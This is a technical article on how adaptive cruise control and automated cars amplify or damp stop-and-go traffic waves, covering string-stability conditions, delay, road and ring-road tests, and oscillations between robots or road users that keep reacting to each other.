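| Period of the oscillation | Ratio per car, k2 = 0.2 | Size after 20 cars | Ratio per car, k2 = 0.55 | Size after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.64 | under 0.001 | 0.70 | under 0.001 |
| 15 s | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
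| 21 s | 1.12 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 30 s | 1.09 | 5.3 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 60 s | 1.03 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A brief tap on the brakes contains oscillations of many periods. The fast ones disappear within a few cars, while those with periods near 21 seconds keep growing. Drivers far enough back experience a slow surge that doesn't look much like the original tap.

The gains in this example are higher than those of many real cars. Gunter and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to seven cars on sale in 2018, and the left side of the condition came out between 0.3 and 0.9.

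### The effect of delay

When the controller receives all its information τ seconds late, the bottom of the fraction becomes

(k1 − ω² · cos(ωτ))² + ((k1 · T + k2) · ω − ω² · sin(ωτ))²

Delay makes almost no difference to very slow oscillations, and the condition k1 · T² + 2 · k2 · T ≥ 2 still applies to them. At shorter periods, delay makes disturbances grow more. In the example with k2 at 0.2, half a second of delay raises the maximum growth from 12% to 24% per car, so after seven cars a disturbance is about 4.5 times its original size instead of 2.2 times. The period at which growth is greatest falls from 21 seconds to about 16.

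Delay can also make a good setting fail. With k2 at 0.55, the line stays string stable up to a delay of about 0.69 seconds, although a single car with the same gains stays stable until the delay reaches about 1.5 seconds. At a delay of one second, an oscillation with a period of about six seconds grows by more than 70% per car, far more than any oscillation grows under the weaker setting without delay. Meeting the stability condition for zero delay is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

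The condition depends on which information is delayed. In Orosz and colleagues' model, drivers who know their own speed immediately compare an old gap with a current speed, which raises the right side of the condition from 2 to 2 · (1 + k1 · T · τ). With half a second of delay, the right side is 2.3, and the setting with k2 at 0.55 fails for slow oscillations too.

Delay also limits how closely automated cars can follow each other. To guarantee string stability when all the information is late, Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, combine the condition without delay with a ceiling on the gains:

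k2 + k1 · T ≤ 1/(2τ)

The condition without delay requires k2 + k1 · T to be greater than 1/T, and the delay adds a ceiling of 1/(2τ) on the same sum. Both conditions can hold only if the time gap T is more than twice the delay τ. As k1 approaches zero, the controller becomes the 1958 model with k2 as its gain, and the ceiling becomes that model's limit of one-half on the gain times the delay.

If the 0.6 seconds that Ji and colleagues give for a combustion car's brakes and engine were all dead time, this rule would require a time gap of more than 1.2 seconds, which is longer than the shortest setting on many ACC systems. Some of the 0.6 seconds is gradual lag, so the true minimum gap may be lower. The ceiling on delay is also slightly lower than necessary, since with k2 at 0.55 it is 0.59 seconds, while the full calculation allows 0.69.

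### Limits on speed and acceleration

In the linear theory, an unstable oscillation grows without limit. Suppose the lead car in the worked example varies its speed by 1 m/s either side of the average, every 21 seconds. The twentieth follower's speed would vary by 10 m/s either side, and its acceleration would peak at 3 m/s². If the average speed were 8 m/s, that car would have to drive backwards for part of each cycle.

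Real cars cannot do this, and ACC systems also limit how hard they accelerate and brake. Li and Zhou calculated how such limits change an oscillation. They replaced each limit with a gain that falls as the swings become larger, then solved for a swing that was consistent all the way around the feedback loop. Their results closely matched simulations. Once a car reaches a limit, its swing is smaller and comes later than the linear theory predicts.

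In one example, a loaded truck that can accelerate or brake at only 1 m/s² follows a car whose acceleration peaks at 3 m/s². The truck's controller has k1 = 1, k2 = 0.4 and T = 0.4 seconds, so the left side of the condition is only 0.48. According to the linear theory, oscillations with periods longer than about five seconds grow, but none of them grew when the truck's acceleration and braking limits were included.

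That result does not make the controller safe to use. The truck's swings are smaller because it cannot brake as hard as the car ahead, and the gap has to absorb the difference. The disturbance was also very large, with the car moving 190 metres either side of its steady position. Limits of this kind only cap a wave's growth, so a small disturbance would still grow until it reached them.

Designers can accept some growth in a disturbance if the line is short. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) presents controllers that give up strict string stability in exchange for small gaps. The researchers simulated 30 identical vehicles to find where the growing demand on the engine and brakes reaches physical or safety limits, which determines how long the line can be. In the worked example, a controller limited to 2 m/s² would reach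 its limit at about the seventeenth follower. This approach suits a group of vehicles whose size the operator controls, unlike a line of ACC cars on an open motorway.

### Large shocks

A line of cars that damps small disturbances may still amplify a large one. *Bifurcation Phenomena in Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flows* analyses a model in which drivers adjust their speed to suit the gap ahead after a time lag. At some traffic densities, smooth flow and stop-and-go flow are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what happened earlier. An unstable oscillation between these two states acts as a threshold. Smaller disturbances die out, and larger ones develop into a jam.

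The threshold exists because real responses are not proportional to the error over the whole range of gaps and speeds. Rothery describes a version of the 1958 model in which the gain is inversely proportional to the spacing, measured from the front of one car to the front of the next. Small disturbances die out as long as the gain times the delay stays below one-half at the closest spacing the cars reach. Data from New York's Lincoln Tunnel suggest a gain of about 7.7 metres per second divided by the spacing. With a delay of one second and a spacing of 20 metres, the gain times the delay is 0.38. If one driver brakes hard and the spacing behind shrinks to 12 metres, the product rises to 0.64, and in the model the disturbance is no longer certain to shrink.

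So a controller that passes the linear test may still fail to absorb an emergency stop. Simulations that try only gentle disturbances can also miss the problem. Orosz and colleagues warn that persistent waves may exist in parts of their model where linear analysis finds steady traffic stable, and that simulation alone may not find them all. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) reports that other researchers have found the same kind of threshold, with large local disturbances setting off jams in traffic that is stable to small ones.

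### Differences between drivers

The growth figures above assume a line of identical cars. When cars differ, total growth in the linear theory is the product of each car's growth ratio. If cars with k2 at 0.2 alternate with cars at 0.55, a 21-second oscillation grows by 12% at each car with the lower setting and shrinks by 7% at each car with the higher one. After 20 cars it is about 1.6 times its original size, compared with 10 times if every car has k2 at 0.2. A minority of well-damped cars can therefore slow the growth without stopping it.

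Human drivers are harder to include because gain and delay differ from driver to driver, and neither stays constant. Rothery notes that a driver behaves as a different "mechanism" under different conditions. A calculation based on the average driver may fail to predict a wave that a few late, strong responses would start.

In *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times*, Ramana and Jabari (2021) simulated drivers with different preferred speeds, spacings and reaction times (about 0.5 to 0.9 seconds). In one run, the lead car slowed slightly. Each follower's own oscillation tended to decay, but the first dip in speed deepened from car to car until the seventh car had to stop. Some cars met a new disturbance before they had settled from the previous one, so they kept oscillating.

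A line of identical drivers would also have produced a wave, so variety among the drivers was probably not the main cause. In dense traffic, the equation reduces to the 1958 model with gain times delay equal to exactly 1 for every driver, whatever the reaction time. At that value each car is stable by itself, but the worst disturbance more than doubles from one car to the next.

Differences in preferred speed mattered more for where the waves went. On the simulated loop road, faster cars collected behind the slowest one in a single long line. In light traffic, stop-and-go waves formed inside this line, travelled backwards and disappeared at its tail. In heavier traffic, the line filled the loop and had no tail, so the waves kept circulating.

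## Whether automated cars amplify or damp traffic waves in road tests

A string-unstable automated car can still improve traffic if it amplifies waves less than the human driver it replaces. If human drivers enlarge a disturbance by 10% per car and an automated car enlarges it by 2%, traffic becomes smoother as more people use the automated car. Many road tests measure string stability without comparing the automated car to human drivers.

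### Production cars with adaptive cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 ACC models from two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles, with one ACC car at a time following a lead car that changed speed on a schedule. Some changes lasted at least 30 seconds, and others were five-second dips of 6 to 20 mph. The gains fitted to each model fell short of the stability condition, and every model was string unstable at both its shortest and longest gap settings.

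The researchers then tested seven identical saloons, all at the shortest gap setting, behind a computer-controlled car travelling at 50 mph. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the car in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below its ACC's minimum operating speed, and its driver had to take over. The speed drop therefore grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars, an average of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop, with the last car's ACC still running, so the models may understate how unstable these cars are.

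The longest gap setting slowed the growth in most models but did not stop it. A longer time gap helps string stability only if the gains stay the same, and in all seven models the fitted gain on speed difference was lower at the longest setting. In the saloon from the line test, the time gap rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, but the gain on speed difference fell by half and the gain on gap error by more than three quarters. The left side of the stability condition therefore rose only from about 0.6 to 0.7, short of the 2 needed for stability. Had the gains stayed at their short-setting values, it would have reached 1.6.

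In European tests, longer gaps could damp a wave, at least on flat ground. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in which ten rented cars, from a Mazda 3 to a Tesla Model X, drove in a line at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. On a nearly flat circular platform, a robot car at the front braked from 30 or 40 km/h and then sped up again. At the shortest gap setting, the drop in speed more than doubled between the first follower and the last. It stayed about the same at the medium setting and shrank by almost half at the longest. Changing the order of the cars did not alter the pattern.

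On a second track, with slopes and curves, the line of cars amplified waves at every gap setting. The lead car was set to a constant speed on cruise control, so the disturbance came from the road. In one run at 30 km/h with the shortest gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h as the cars started to climb a slope, and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h. Each car had to respond to the slope as well as to the slowing car ahead, so a controller that damps waves on a flat track may not do so on an ordinary road. At the longest gap setting, most of the amplification happened among the first few cars.

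The damping on the flat track may also depend on low speed. At 30 km/h, the longest setting could give time gaps of more than four seconds. For the longest settings they tested, Gunter and colleagues fitted time gaps of about 1.7 to 2.1 seconds. These exclude the distance a car keeps at a standstill. Including it would raise most of them to only about three seconds at 30 km/h, and to less at motorway speeds.

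Short gaps let more cars use a road, but Ciuffo and colleagues found that a wave cancels much of this advantage. After the lead car slowed from 40 to 20 km/h, the line carried fewer cars per hour while speeding up again than it had while slowing. The difference was 407 cars per hour at the shortest gap setting, 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. While speeding up, the short-gap line carried about as many cars per hour as the medium-gap line.

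The short-gap line was also less safe. In several runs, a driver or the automatic emergency braking had to intervene to prevent a possible crash. The researchers, who were riding in the cars, doubted that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

Some models may already damp traffic waves. The Toyota RAV4 appeared to damp them at every gap setting on both tracks, while the Mercedes GLE and the Mazda 3 seemed to cause most of the waves' growth on the hilly track at the longest gap setting. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that the cars' positions in the line could explain these results.

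### Why one car can do both

The same car can amplify one disturbance and damp another. Li and colleagues had a human driver slow by 5 or 10 mph (2.2 or 4.5 m/s) in front of an electric car with adaptive cruise control (ACC), then speed up again. At 35 mph and the smallest gap setting, the ACC car's speed fell on average 0.43 m/s more than the leader's. At 65 mph and a medium gap setting, it fell 0.39 m/s less. These differences are roughly 10 to 20% of the leader's drop in speed. The ACC car was more likely to amplify the disturbance when the leader braked harder.

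A car that shrinks one short dip in speed can still be string unstable, because it may amplify slower oscillations. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) tested a 2015 electric car and found its adaptive cruise control string unstable at both the closest and furthest following settings. In the paper's simulations, however, a moderately long line of these cars damped some disturbances.

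Long lines of ACC cars are also hard to keep together on public roads. Ciuffo and colleagues describe an earlier drive in which seven cars with Level 2 automation covered almost 500 kilometres of public roads, and the line became unstable when all seven had ACC on. According to Li and colleagues, other drivers kept changing lanes into that line and breaking it up. Li's own team could not use the longest gap setting on their car because other drivers cut in so often. Every human driver who joins the line changes how a wave passes through it, so the wave growth measured on a track may overstate the growth on roads where few cars use ACC. Any such overstatement shrinks as ACC spreads, and by mid-2018 buyers could already get it on 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States.

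### Waves on a ring road

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a single-lane ring with nothing in the way, and stop-and-go waves still formed. Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with one car that could switch to automated control. A person drove it until waves became noticeable, then the researchers switched on the controller and the waves died down. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a review of such experiments, reports that damping the waves cut emissions from the whole ring by 15 to 73%.

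This is strong evidence that the switch caused the change, because the same drivers were on the same road before and after it. It does not show that every automated car would have the same effect. Stern's team had chosen a controller for its ability to calm traffic, and one automated car had to compensate for about 20 human drivers.

In a rough calculation where each of 20 human drivers enlarges a wave by 3%, the wave is 1.8 times as large after passing all of them. To offset that growth, the automated car has to reduce the wave to about 55% of the size at which it arrives. If each driver enlarges it by 10%, the automated car has to reduce it to about 15%. In either case, an automated car that only avoids amplifying waves would not be enough.

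A ring with one automated car resembles an endless single lane with automated cars spaced evenly along it. On a real motorway, the automated cars would be spaced unevenly, and drivers could change lanes into the gaps they leave. Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, point out that waves on a ring can die out over time and still grow as they pass from one human driver to the next. Guaranteeing that no oscillation grows would take more automated cars.

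Their analysis gives another reason for caution about small experiments. In their model, a ring of human drivers becomes harder to keep stable as more cars join, even if the ring grows to keep the spacing the same. A few drivers may therefore circulate smoothly when a larger group driving the same way would form a wave.

### Automated cars among human drivers

Zheng and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of automated cars remains as more human drivers join the line. In October 2021, they ran six cars with programmable speed controllers on a straight track in China. The lead car held a steady 20 or 30 km/h, so the oscillations came from the cars behind it. For comparison, people drove the six cars by hand in the same lines.

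When the six automated cars were the only followers, their speeds varied very little, though the variation grew slightly towards the back. When three human drivers were added, making a line of ten cars including the leader, the line's average speed varied only about a quarter to a third as much as when people drove every car. With six or 13 human drivers added, the automated cars made no significant difference to how the oscillation grew along the line.

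This does not establish a threshold between 50% and 67% automated cars. The tests included only four runs of each all-human line, at two speeds, so they could have missed a modest benefit. In the longest line at 30 km/h, switching on the automated cars halved the variation in the line's average speed, although the growth in speed variation from car to car looked much the same.

Longer gaps may explain part of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues told the human drivers to follow closely, as they would on a busy expressway, while the automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds. At 20 km/h, the ten-car line was 102 metres long under human control and 133 metres long with the automation switched on. Human drivers might also have produced a smoother line if they had left the same gaps. The longer line also carried fewer cars per hour.

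In a much larger trial in November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars received target speeds based on traffic conditions further ahead, so they could start slowing before they reached a jam. Members of the consortium have since reported less variation in speed near the controlled cars, and a trend towards lower fuel use.

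The Tennessee trial is closer to everyday driving than any ring or test-track experiment, but it is harder to interpret because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the 100 cars. Differences in demand, in weather, or between the stretches of traffic that the researchers compared could explain some of the change. The trial also provides little evidence about ordinary ACC, which doesn't receive information about a jam several kilometres away.

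### Whether human drivers damp waves

The ring experiments and Zheng's all-human lines suggest that people amplify waves. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue instead that human drivers damp waves and that production ACC turns small disturbances into stop-and-go traffic. Their main example of human driving comes from an experiment in Hefei, China, in which 25 cars drove single file along a straight highway. No wave formed in the run they present.

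The study had no matching line of real ACC cars, so it used a simulated one. Its 24 identical followers had gains based on the field tests by Gunter and colleagues, and they followed the real leader's recorded speed. Six bands of slow traffic appeared and grew stronger as they travelled backwards. In four such comparisons, the simulated ACC line used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel as the human one.

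The smooth run does not represent the whole Hefei experiment, because the four human runs that Zhou and colleagues selected for the fuel comparison range from smooth driving to "strongly amplified oscillation". They cite a 2015 paper by Jiang and colleagues as the source of the Hefei data. Zheng and colleagues cite the same paper and two others as evidence that oscillations grow along a line of human drivers. The 2022 and 2026 papers share three authors. According to the report on the 2015 electric car, human driving alone also caused jams in a 51-car experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

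A more basic problem is that the accelerations reported for the simulated ACC line imply braking beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. Zhou and colleagues limited the controller's commands to 3 m/s² in either direction, but the typical (root-mean-square) acceleration in their calmest scenario was 6.2 m/s². They explain that the figure includes hard braking. However, speeding up and slowing down must roughly cancel out over a whole run, so if no car sped up at more than 3 m/s², some cars must have braked at more than 12 m/s² to produce that figure. In the most disturbed scenario, the braking would have had to exceed 20 m/s².

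The real ACC cars that Li and colleagues measured mostly kept their acceleration within 1.5 m/s², although in a much shorter line. Track tests show that production ACC does amplify waves in many conditions, but the size of the effect in this simulation, including the extra fuel, is not a reliable guide to real traffic.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the smooth human run to variation in how people follow. The longest gaps that drivers left increased gradually with speed up to a turning point, somewhere between 14 and 34 km/h, and much faster above it. ACC gaps had no such turning point. A driver with a long gap can let it shrink for a while and brake gently, so the driver behind sees a smaller disturbance.

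This mechanism is plausible, since longer time gaps generally help string stability. But Zhou and colleagues did not test it by removing the variation from a model of human drivers and checking whether waves then grew. Zheng and colleagues instead modeled variation as a source of oscillations. In their simulation, each human driver's preferred time gap wanders at random between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds, and the model reproduces the oscillations that grew behind a steady leader. A driver who happens to have a long gap can absorb a disturbance, but a driver who decides to close up or drop back can create one.

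Differences in how oscillations grow along a line of cars may explain some of the disagreement. According to Zheng and colleagues, oscillations in lines of human drivers grow quickly over the first cars and then more slowly. In the linear model of identical ACC cars, growth instead speeds up until the cars reach their limits. An ACC line could therefore be smoother than a human one over the first few cars but much rougher after 20 cars.

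Ciuffo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having people and ACC drive the same group of cars around the same hilly track. They measured the energy needed to move each car, which rises when the car repeatedly slows and speeds up. The table shows how much more energy the followers used, on average, than the leader.

| Who controlled the followers | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
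| Human drivers | 13.6% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| ACC, longest gap | 9.6% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
| ACC, shortest gap | 28.9% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| ACC, mostly shortest gaps, with one or two cars at the longest | 20.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |

Human drivers did better than short-gap ACC at all three speeds, and long-gap ACC did better than human drivers at two of them. However, results varied considerably between runs, the researchers warned the human drivers by radio about possible hazards ahead, and energy use is only an indirect measure of a wave. Still, the human-driven followers used more energy than the leader, which suggests that people don't reliably smooth out disturbances.

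Other comparisons conflict. Zheng and colleagues' review includes a motorway test in which ACC followers used 2.7 to 20.5% more energy than human drivers, and a separate experiment in which automated cars always used less fuel than human-driven ones. The evidence suggests that human drivers usually amplify waves, though a particular line of cars may stay smooth. ACC at its shortest gap setting probably amplifies waves more than human drivers do. At longer settings, it could amplify them more or less than human drivers do.

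### What separates amplifying systems from damping ones

Part of the difference comes from the gains. Zheng and colleagues set both gains to 0.3 and the time gap to 1.5 seconds, which puts the left side of the stability condition at about 1.6. Their cars were therefore still string unstable, but much less so than the seven production models, whose values were only 0.3 to 0.9. Without any delay, the worst oscillation would grow by about 2% per car. With half a second of gradual lag in the engine and brakes, close to what the researchers measured in most of their cars, it would grow by about 7%. That fits the slight growth they saw when all the followers were automated and is far below the 23% per car in Gunter and colleagues' line.

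The smoother cars responded more strongly to gap errors, with at least four times the gain of any of the seven production models. When a car corrects its gap weakly, it lets the gap shrink for too long and then has to drop below the speed of the car ahead to restore it. The next car has to respond to that larger drop. At the back of an unstable line, the braking becomes violent, and a driver there would probably call the system overreactive. Stronger gains help only within limits set by latency, so a car that responds slowly could not simply copy Zheng's settings.

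The gap setting also matters, and drivers of production cars choose it themselves. One driver may select the shortest gap to discourage others from cutting in, while another with the same model selects the longest. In the Hungarian tests, switching one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line to the longest setting reduced the whole line's energy use by 6 to 10%. Both the switched cars and the cars behind them benefited.

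The systems also had different purposes. Stern's team and the CIRCLES consortium set out to calm traffic, while carmakers sell ACC as a comfort feature. *OpenACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (2022) notes that carmakers have no explicit performance requirements to meet. Passengers notice abrupt braking in their own car, but a wave that forms ten cars behind doesn't directly affect them or the manufacturer.

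### Newer cars and robotaxis

Gunter's, Ciuffo's and Li's teams tested production cars from model years 2015 to 2019, whose ACC systems may not represent those now on sale. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still used gains from the earlier field tests, and wrote that there was no large dataset of ACC cars driving in long lines in natural conditions.

Regulation does not ensure that newer systems are better. In 2020, the United Nations adopted its first rules for approving automated vehicles, covering systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that these rules set a minimum time gap but include no test of string stability. The minimum is also close to the gaps they had measured in ACC cars, some of which amplified waves.

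None of these experiments measured how a disturbance passes through a line of cars that includes a robotaxi. A robotaxi's planner chooses its own following distance and can respond to traffic beyond the car directly ahead, so gains fitted to an ACC system cannot describe its behavior. A robotaxi could damp waves better than ACC, or amplify them if it brakes late or more cautiously than necessary. Measuring its effect would require the same kind of test used on the ACC systems, with several instrumented cars following a lead car whose speed is controlled.

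## When two road users keep reacting to each other

In 2015, a Google self-driving car and a cyclist met at a four-way stop in Austin, Texas. The cyclist was doing a track stand, balancing on a stationary bike with both feet on the pedals by rocking it slightly. According to the cyclist's online account, which Bajekal quotes in Time, the car began to cross, the bike rolled forward an inch, and the car stopped. The car then moved again, the cyclist rocked the bike, and the car stopped again. This went on for "about 2 full minutes", and the car never got past the middle of the junction.

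*A Cyclist's Encounter with an Indecisive Google Self-Driving Car* (Crowe, 2015) contains a second account from the same cyclist, Gregg Tatum. In this version, the car had reached its stop line a fraction of a second before the bike and had the right of way. It moved and stopped three times, with pauses of several seconds, and then drove on. Three such cycles would probably take less than two minutes, so the earlier figure may be an overestimate.

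The car was clearly reacting to the bike, but it is less certain that the bike was reacting to the car. Tatum said the car's movement forced him to rock the handlebars. However, anyone doing a track stand has to make small corrections, and some of his would have come at those moments even with no car there. The car stopped repeatedly, but the stops did not get larger or more violent. The case also rests on one witness's memory of software that is now more than ten years old.

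### Oscillation, livelock and deadlock

Engineers who work with groups of robots distinguish several ways the robots can get stuck. Müller (2025) defines them for warehouse vehicles in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, but the definitions also suit road traffic.

In a deadlock, each party stays stopped because it is waiting for something that another holds. Müller lists four conditions for this, which date from a 1971 paper on computer resources: only one party can use each resource at a time, parties keep what they have while they wait for more, nobody can take it from them, and the chain of waiting forms a circle. Four cars blocking one another inside a junction meet all four conditions. Two drivers who have stopped at their lines, each waiting for the other to go, are in a looser kind of deadlock, because neither occupies the space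 the other needs and either could end it by driving off.

In a livelock, the parties keep moving or reacting but make no useful progress. Müller's example is two warehouse machines that repeatedly reach for the same shelf, detect a possible collision, and both retreat. This livelock is also an oscillation because the machines keep returning to the same states. Two robots that kept dodging each other in new ways would be in a livelock without oscillating. Speeds oscillate in a stop-and-go wave on a motorway, but the wave is not a livelock because every car still gets where it is going.

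By these definitions, the Austin encounter was a short livelock in the form of an oscillation. The example is imperfect because the car gained a little ground with each attempt.

In a 2009 test, a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, which they never did, according to ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, which summarises a New York Times report. Slashdot's *How Autonomous Cars' Safety Features Clash With Normal Driving* quotes the newspaper as saying that the drivers "kept inching forward, looking for the advantage".

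This was what computer scientists call starvation, in which one party never gets its turn because others keep taking it. It was not a deadlock or a livelock, because the other drivers were getting through. Nor was it an oscillation, because the car waited without repeating any action.

Google's remedy was to let the car inch forward at four-way stops while checking whether others were letting it go. *Adventures in teaching self-driving cars* (Wei, 2013) quotes a New Yorker article in which Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's project, calls such nudging "a kind of communication". A driver who sees the car edging into the junction knows it is about to take its turn, and can hold back or move up in response.

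The remedy of inching forward instead of staying still also made a new problem possible. Other people can react to the car's movement, and if the car stops whenever they move, they can get caught in a repeating cycle with it. In Austin, the car began each cycle by inching forward.

### When both sides make the whole correction

A small model illustrates how two sensible responses can combine to produce an unstable one. Nobody has fitted it to real drivers.

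Suppose an automated car and a human driver are approaching each other on a narrow street, and the gap at which they would pass is 40 centimetres too small. Both notice the same shortfall and steer away at the same moment. The automated car corrects a fraction *a* of the shortfall, and the human driver corrects a fraction *h*. The error that remains is

new error = (1 − a − h) · old error

If each road user makes the whole correction, *a* and *h* are both 1 and the multiplier is −1. Each moves over by 40 centimetres, so the gap becomes 40 centimetres too large. Both then move back by 40 centimetres, and the original shortfall returns. If each makes half the correction, the error disappears in one round.

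| Car's share, a | Driver's share, h | Multiplier per round | Error after five rounds, from a shortfall of 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 cm too little |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 3 cm too much |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 40 cm too much |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 2.2 m too much |

The error shrinks when the two shares add up to between 0 and 2. Above 2, it changes sign and grows with every round. In the last row, either party's corrections would shrink the error if the other did nothing. A share of 1.5 overshoots but halves the error each round, and a share of 0.9 removes 90% of it in one round. Together they multiply the size of the error by 1.4 each round. Hotel guests adjusting their showers in O'Reilly's simulation had the same problem.

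This result requires the car and the driver to act at the same moment. If the car moves first and the driver sees the outcome before responding, the multiplier is (1 − a) · (1 − h). With shares of 1.5 and 0.9, only 5% of the error remains after both have acted. The model has no explicit delay, but acting simultaneously has the same effect as one, because each responds to a situation that the other is already changing.

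The model also treats too much space as an error. A driver who was happy to keep the extra 40 centimetres would end the oscillation at the first overshoot, so it continues only when both road users have some reason to move back.

### Sharing the correction

Robots often do have a reason to go back, because the detour takes them away from their goals. Roboticists met this problem with the velocity obstacle, a widely used method of avoiding collisions. A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities (speeds and directions) that would eventually lead to a collision if the other robot kept its present velocity. In each planning cycle, the robot chooses a velocity outside this set, usually the one that leads most directly to its goal.

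This method works well around objects that do not react. When two robots use it on each other, both swerve. In the next cycle, each finds that the other is now heading elsewhere, so its original course appears safe, and both turn back. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes this oscillation as a known fault that prompted several later methods. In the small model, both shares are 1. The fault is in the prediction, so faster computers and more accurate sensors would not remove it.

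Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, had each robot do half the work. A robot's new velocity is the average of its current one and one that lies outside the velocity obstacle. If *v* is the robot's current velocity, it rules out a new velocity *v′* whenever

2v′ − v lies inside the velocity obstacle

Under the reciprocal method, each robot in effect assumes that the other will make an equal and opposite change. Suppose two robots are driving straight at each other and need a relative sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second to pass safely. Under the older method, each moves sideways at 0.4, then finds that going straight looks safe again. Under the reciprocal method, each moves sideways at 0.2. If one then considers going straight, it assumes the other would also go straight and they would collide, so it keeps to its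 new course.

The proof that the robots do not oscillate relies on this symmetry. When the two robots change their velocities by equal and opposite amounts, the average of their velocities stays the same. The position of the set of forbidden velocities depends only on that average, so the set does not move. The old velocities are therefore still forbidden, and the new ones are still the nearest allowed velocities.

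The guarantee depends on both robots reasoning in the same way. Each must also pick the allowed velocity closest to its current one, which ensures that they pass on the same side. Van den Berg and colleagues show that unequal shares also work, so one robot can have priority, provided that the two shares add up to 1. The robots don't have to communicate, but they do need to know each other's exact shape, position and velocity.

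A human driver has not agreed to any of this. In the small model, an automated car with a share of 0.5 is still fairly safe from oscillation, because the error grows only if the driver's share exceeds 1.5. But if the driver has not noticed the car, half the shortfall remains after one round and a quarter after two, and that correction may be too slow when the vehicles are close.

Even robots that all follow the reciprocal rule can get stuck. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* (Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, 2011) points out that a robot has to reach its goal, so in practice it chooses the allowed velocity closest to its preferred velocity, not its current one. Two robots may then choose different sides on which to pass, which leads to a "reciprocal dance", like two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way. A third robot nearby can also cause a dance by blocking the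 best option. Snape and colleagues found an arrangement in which the dance never ends.

The remedy is to make a robot that tries to pass on the wrong side do the whole correction, while a robot on the correct side does only half. Robots can still start out on the wrong side, but they no longer keep oscillating. The method produced smooth paths in tests with small wheeled robots under an overhead camera. In simulations with several hundred robots, occasional collisions or deadlocks still seemed possible when no safe velocity was left.

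On most roads, traffic law determines which side vehicles pass on. It also determines who goes first at a four-way stop, but the order depends on who arrived first, and two drivers who arrive almost together may disagree about that. Cars therefore seem more likely to keep reacting to each other over whose turn it is than over which way to steer.

### A human driver behind a responsive car

Szaksz, Orosz and Stepan (2025), in *Guided Control of Human Drivers*, tested a two-way reaction with real people in a driving simulator. An automated car drove ahead of a human driver and responded both to a target speed and to the speed of the driver behind:

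acceleration = B · (target speed − own speed) + C · (follower's speed − own speed)

Here B and C are gains. The two cars' speeds on the right-hand side are 0.4 seconds old, while the target speed is current. The human driver was also responding to the automated car, so the two formed a feedback loop. Setting C to zero removes the loop and leaves an ordinary car that follows a target speed.

Nine people aged 24 to 30 each drove with 79 combinations of the two gains. They watched the car ahead on a monitor and controlled their own speed with pedals. Every run began with both cars travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and then the target speed rose and fell in a fixed pattern. The researchers removed the speedometer when they noticed that people were learning the pattern and using the speedometer to drive instead of reacting to the car ahead.

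When C was zero, the automated car tracked its target closely and the driver behind overshot slightly. A moderate positive C made the automated car wait for the driver a little, which smoothed its speed and made it easier to follow. When C was large, the automated car strayed far from its target.

Once the combined gain passed a certain level, the automated car began to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. The oscillation came mostly from the car's own controller. If the driver behind holds a nearly steady speed, the car behaves like the simplest delayed controller, with a gain of B + C. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, its swings grow when the gain exceeds 3.9 per second and have a period of about 1.6 seconds, which matches what Szaksz and colleagues recorded. The simulation kept the swings from growing indefinitely by limiting the car to 3 m/s² of acceleration and 7 m/s² of braking.

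The drivers did not respond to these fast swings, perhaps partly because there was little to see. A smooth swing with a period of 1.6 seconds and a peak acceleration of 3 m/s² moves a car only about 20 centimetres ahead of or behind where it would be at a steady speed. The driver model in the paper would barely have responded either. With the gains that Szaksz and colleagues use for their theoretical charts and a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, the follower's speed varies less than a tenth as much as the leader's, so the human driver effectively breaks the feedback loop at that frequency.

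Slow swings affect the follower more. At one setting close to the calculated stability limit, the automated car's speed rose and fell widely about every seven seconds, with a small, fast oscillation on top. With the same peak acceleration, a swing that slow moves a car almost four metres either way, which is easy to notice. In the same driver model, the follower's speed then varies nearly 60% as much as the leader's. The automated car responds to that variation, so the two cars keep reacting to each other.

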